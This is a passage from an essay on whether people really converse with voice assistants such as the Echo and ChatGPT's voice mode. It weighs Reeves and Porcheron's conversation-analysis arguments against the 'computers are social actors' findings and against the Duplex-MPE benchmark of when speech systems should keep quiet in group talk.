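Porcheron and colleagues then ask the reader to imagine a person in place of Lilly's phone. It would be rude to shout at that person, to tell Karl to "ask it" or to have somebody else repeat the question, and it would be rude of the person not to reply. People also called the assistant "it", although manufacturers had given it a man's or a woman's voice. The researchers conclude that the friends treated the assistant as a machine, however human the exchange seemed.

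Some of this evidence is weak. People type full questions into search engines without treating them as participants in a conversation, so asking a phone a question proves little. The pronoun doesn't prove much either, since Emma Kent called the Echo "she" while it was working just as badly for her family. The shouting is stronger evidence. People who raise their voices to a grandparent who is hard of hearing usually soften it somehow, but nobody at Lilly's table did.

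### The case against the word "conversation"

By 2018, Porcheron and colleagues, now including Reeves, had taken a firmer position. They called "conversational interaction" a "misnomer" because it confuses using a device during a conversation with having a conversation with it.

Porcheron and colleagues start their argument from the adjacency pair. The words "can you reach the salt?" could be a request or a question about how far someone can reach. They become a request when the other person passes the salt and the speaker accepts it. Porcheron and colleagues sum this up as "answers make the question". An assistant's replies also form pairs with what people say, but its designers have decided in advance how it will treat each kind of input.

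The main example is the Kents' attempt to start a quiz on an Echo. The Echo replied to an instruction as if it were a question. A person can do that too, for instance by saying "are you asking me, or telling me?", and the speaker then has to deal with the challenge. The Kents instead treated the Echo's reply as a fault and tried other words.

That is real evidence, but it comes from a device that was failing, and the paper has less evidence about how people treat a reply that works. "Do Animals Have Accents?" also states beforehand that it will not analyse the device as a participant, so its conclusion is partly an assumption it started from.

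Reeves developed the argument in *Conversation considered harmful?* (2019), a three-page paper for the first conference on "conversational user interfaces". He did not object to saying that people talk to these devices, since people also talk to cats and voice recorders. But he argued that conversation implies that the parties understand each other and produce meaning together. Each turn shows how the speaker has understood the one before, and the other person can correct that understanding in the next. He doubted that anyone would seriously say they were having a conversation with a voice interface.

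On this account, people do all the work of fitting a device into their talk. They find a moment to make the request, phrase it in a form the software will accept, and then make sense of the output for everyone else. Reeves adds in a footnote that AI systems can never do this work.

Reeves still wanted designers to use the idea of conversation. He proposed "conversation-sensitive design", which concentrates on how a device fits into and around people's talk rather than on giving it conversational abilities. A designer who took this advice would worry more about whether Susan can start a quiz on the Echo without bringing dinner to a halt than about whether the device sounds like a good talker.

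Reeves expected the objections that research systems were already far better than the products he and his colleagues had recorded, and that better technology or more training data would soon solve the remaining problems. He replied by citing Lucy Suchman's studies, by then more than thirty years old, of people using a photocopier with an AI-driven help system. Suchman had found that what people could draw on among themselves differed from what the machine could draw on. People, in turn, had only limited access to what the machine was doing and to the designers' reasons for it. Reeves argued that voice interfaces still had these divisions and that better technology would not remove them.

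Suchman's photocopier study is a good reason not to assume that a machine has followed what people are doing, but it is weaker support for the forecast that machines never will. It shows that a machine with little access to a situation will misread it, but cameras, microphones and better software can all give it more access. Reeves needed a further argument that this could never be enough, and he relied mostly on his account of meaning.

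### Are people polite to machines without thinking?

By contrast, Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that the machine is a person. Their slogan for this was "computers are social actors". If they are right, it hardly matters that Lilly called her phone "it", because she could have known it was a machine and still responded to it socially.

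The best-known evidence is about politeness. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), people worked with a computer and then evaluated it. Those who did the evaluation on the same computer were kinder than those who did it on a different computer or on paper. In other experiments from the same research programme, people applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned their favours. They also thought a television set labelled "specialist" showed better programmes than one labelled "generalist".

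The politeness result looks less reliable now. A database of replications lists one attempt, by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020, and records it as failed. They studied people's responses to robots, so they did not directly test the original experiment. Heyselaar (2023) draws a broader conclusion, stated in the title *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"). Neither finding rules out such effects with voice assistants, because people may no longer be polite to a desktop computer but still respond socially to something that talks.

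Reeves and Porcheron (2022), in *Conversational AI*, used the home recordings to argue that people's dealings with assistants are far from mindless. They describe these dealings as regulation, in which people continually manage what the device picks up, who gets to use it and what its output counts as.

In one recording, Susan Kent asked her family how to tell Alexa that she had bought some items on her shopping list. The Echo detected its wake word and began reading the list aloud. Susan was surprised and somebody laughed, but nobody told the device off for interrupting. When she addressed it directly, it read the list again. Between two items, Carl told her what to say, leaving out the wake word so that his advice would not set off the Echo.

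Another household had asked the Echo for music by Kate Bush, and it had failed to find any. Joanne began to ask it who sang a certain song, then hesitated. Rob quietly supplied the title, "Wuthering Heights", and Joanne repeated it more loudly for the Echo, which named Kate Bush. Joanne laughed. She and Rob had worked out together which words were for the device.

Reeves and Porcheron interpret Isabel's mock apology to the Echo at the New Year's party in the same way. She uses a politeness rule to tease a friend, which is hard to explain with a theory that people apply such rules automatically.

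This account of Isabel is convincing, and it also fits the laughter at Liam's "please". But Carl also included a "please" in the wording he suggested for the shopping list, and his was not obviously a joke. Nass's theory predicts this kind of small courtesy, and Reeves and Porcheron do not discuss it. Perhaps Carl thought the word would help.

The recordings show only what people make visible to each other, so they cannot really refute Nass and colleagues, whose experiments looked for a bias that people did not notice in themselves. Someone could manage an Echo very skilfully all evening and still rate it too kindly on a questionnaire afterwards. Reeves and Porcheron have a stronger case when they say that the theory misses most of what happens when several people use a device together.

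### Recordings with ChatGPT

Reeves wrote all of this before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He had also already posted *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence* that June. He and Porcheron mentioned GPT-3, an earlier language model, but were unimpressed. They doubted that better voice assistants would affect their argument, because people would still have to adapt what they did to whatever device they had.

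In the 2025 recordings by Rudaz and colleagues, a woman with impaired sight was using ChatGPT's voice mode for the first time and wanted it to read her a newspaper. Like a considerate listener, she said "oui" or "d'accord" when it told her what it had found or was about to read. Five times, the voice mode broke off soon after starting its next sentence. After the fifth, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, and she gave no more of these responses aloud in the remaining several minutes.

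Rudaz and colleagues infer from OpenAI's developer documentation that the voice mode used silence to detect the end of a turn. It apparently treated any speech followed by a pause as something to answer. Between people, "d'accord" at such a moment means "go on", and the listener can rely on the speaker to hear it that way. She could not rely on the voice mode to do so, which is very close to what Reeves had said about meaning. After one of the interruptions, however, it went back to reading without commenting on her "okay", and Rudaz and colleagues credit it with some conversational competence for that.

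Better speech detection may even make people work harder to keep a remark from a device. In 2022, two visitors to a French museum could keep a remark from a robot called Pepper by turning away and speaking quietly. The card players in Brittany went further and whispered or mouthed words to keep ChatGPT from responding. They didn't try to hide their gestures from the phone's camera, since only speech triggered a reply. Rudaz and colleagues warn that the two settings differ too much for a general comparison.

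*Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026) reports, from video evidence, that people sometimes bring ChatGPT into an interaction as a co-participant, depending on how it fits into the timing of what they are doing. This seems to partly contradict Reeves's 2019 argument that users do not treat these systems as part of the conversation.

### Can an assistant tell when to keep quiet?

A full-duplex speech system processes incoming sound continuously, even while it speaks, so in principle it can stop when someone interrupts or carry on when a listener only says "mm". Rudaz and colleagues found that almost no commercial products used such systems when they wrote, though researchers had already built several.

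In a group, a system also has to work out whether anyone is talking to it. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Duplex-MPE*, tested whether eight systems could do this. They used a language model to write 2,000 scenes in which three or four people talk in the presence of an assistant called Aria, and generated the voices with speech software. Each scene has two versions. In one, somebody addresses a request to Aria by name, and in the other, only the context shows that the request is for Aria. The systems received spoken instructions about when to answer, followed by the conversation, with no transcript or speaker labels.

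Ma and colleagues count four kinds of failure:

- The system does not begin a new reply within five seconds of a request to Aria.
- It speaks after the request but gives a wrong answer.
- It speaks when people are addressing each other, thinking aloud or merely mentioning Aria. A brief acknowledgement does not count as a failure.
- It is still talking two seconds after a person begins to answer the question for it or to say that no answer is needed, or it starts talking again soon afterwards.

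The table gives the success rates for the scenes in which the request names Aria.

| System | Stayed silent when it should | Began a reply in time | Answered correctly, if it spoke | Stopped when a person stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 93% | 95% | 45% | 56% |
| Voila | 84% | 80% | 1% | 91% |
| Freeze-Omni | 82% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Realtime-Venus-Audio | 60% | 83% | 23% | 36% |
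| Moshika-RL-Seamless | 48% | 88% | 2% | 6% |
| FLM-Audio | 40% | 54% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Moshi | 28% | 63% | 1% | 19% |
| PersonaPlex | 4% | 76% | 2% | 1% |

PersonaPlex kept quiet in only 840 of the 20,360 stretches where it should have, while MiniCPM-o spoke in about one in fourteen of them. When people made requests of each other or of another device, MiniCPM-o intruded on only 4% of the requests. Freeze-Omni hardly spoke when it should have kept quiet, but it also hardly spoke when people asked it for something, so its silence is weak evidence that it could tell when to speak.

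The last column needs some care because Ma and colleagues scored stopping only when a system had started its reply after the question and was still talking when the person interrupted. That gave 1,661 cases for MiniCPM-o but only 76 for PersonaPlex, which had usually started talking before the question ended.

It is less clear how the systems decided that a request was for them. Each responded about equally often whether or not the speaker named Aria, with differences of at most 1.2 percentage points. They may have inferred the addressee from context, or the name may have made no difference to them. The first explanation is more plausible for MiniCPM-o, since it mostly did not respond to requests meant for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from a written transcript with the speakers labelled, but still responded to only 30% of the requests that did not name Aria, compared with 95% of those that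 did.

*Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It tested models that work from video and sound, and found that the best of them became significantly worse at identifying who was speaking to whom when the researchers anonymised the people in the clips.

Duplex-MPE is easier than the café in one respect, because its human speakers take turns with silences between them, whereas Lilly's table had two conversations going at once. All eight systems have weights that anyone can download, and Ma and colleagues tested no commercial voice product. The results therefore show that a system can keep quiet at the right time, at least with tidy artificial speech, but not how well the assistants most people use can do it.

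### Which of Reeves's forecasts have held up?

Newer systems have reduced several of the practical problems that Reeves had with an Echo. Cédric told ChatGPT, without a special command, that his friend preferred three cards, and it accepted the new number at once. He could also interrupt it. But most of the systems in Duplex-MPE still have difficulty telling whom a speaker is addressing, and the woman with the newspaper had to give up a habit of ordinary listening.

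Some of what Reeves wrote in 2019 is now out of date. He said that even the best systems offered only "pre-configured" ways of handling conversation. That described the Echo well, but a language model composes its reply to fit what people have said so far. He also thought statistical pattern matching was unlikely to solve the problems he had raised, starting with how anyone knows that an utterance is a question. Language models learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text, and they can now usually tell a question from an instruction. People also say in earnest that they have had a conversation with ChatGPT. This matters because Reeves himself insisted that the people talking, not researchers, decide what kind of activity they are engaged in.

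Reeves's forecast that the interaction would still break down in places has proved more accurate. When Guillaume answered Cédric's question by raising three fingers, everyone at the table took that as the answer, but ChatGPT went on to recommend ten cards. Rudaz and colleagues make a more modest case for studies like theirs than Reeves did. They argue that people have to get along with the systems they have, whatever laboratories may build next.

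The claim about meaning is harder to test, and it is in tension with Reeves's own approach. He follows Wittgenstein in looking for meaning in what people do with words rather than in their heads, yet he says these systems lack "meaning and understanding". If a reply helps to make an utterance a question, and the person who asked accepts the reply, Reeves cannot dismiss it just because there is no understanding inside the machine. He needs to point to something missing from the exchange itself.

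One candidate is accountability, meaning that people can ask each other to explain what they have said and hold each other to it. When ChatGPT recommended ten cards and then called three perfect, one player smiled and laughed quietly, and the game went on. That player was Rudaz, so the reaction was not a naive one. Nobody asked ChatGPT to explain itself, whereas a friend who changed position like that would probably have been teased. If recordings showed groups routinely demanding such explanations from a voice assistant and treating the answers as they would a friend's, that would be evidence against Reeves's view by his own standards.
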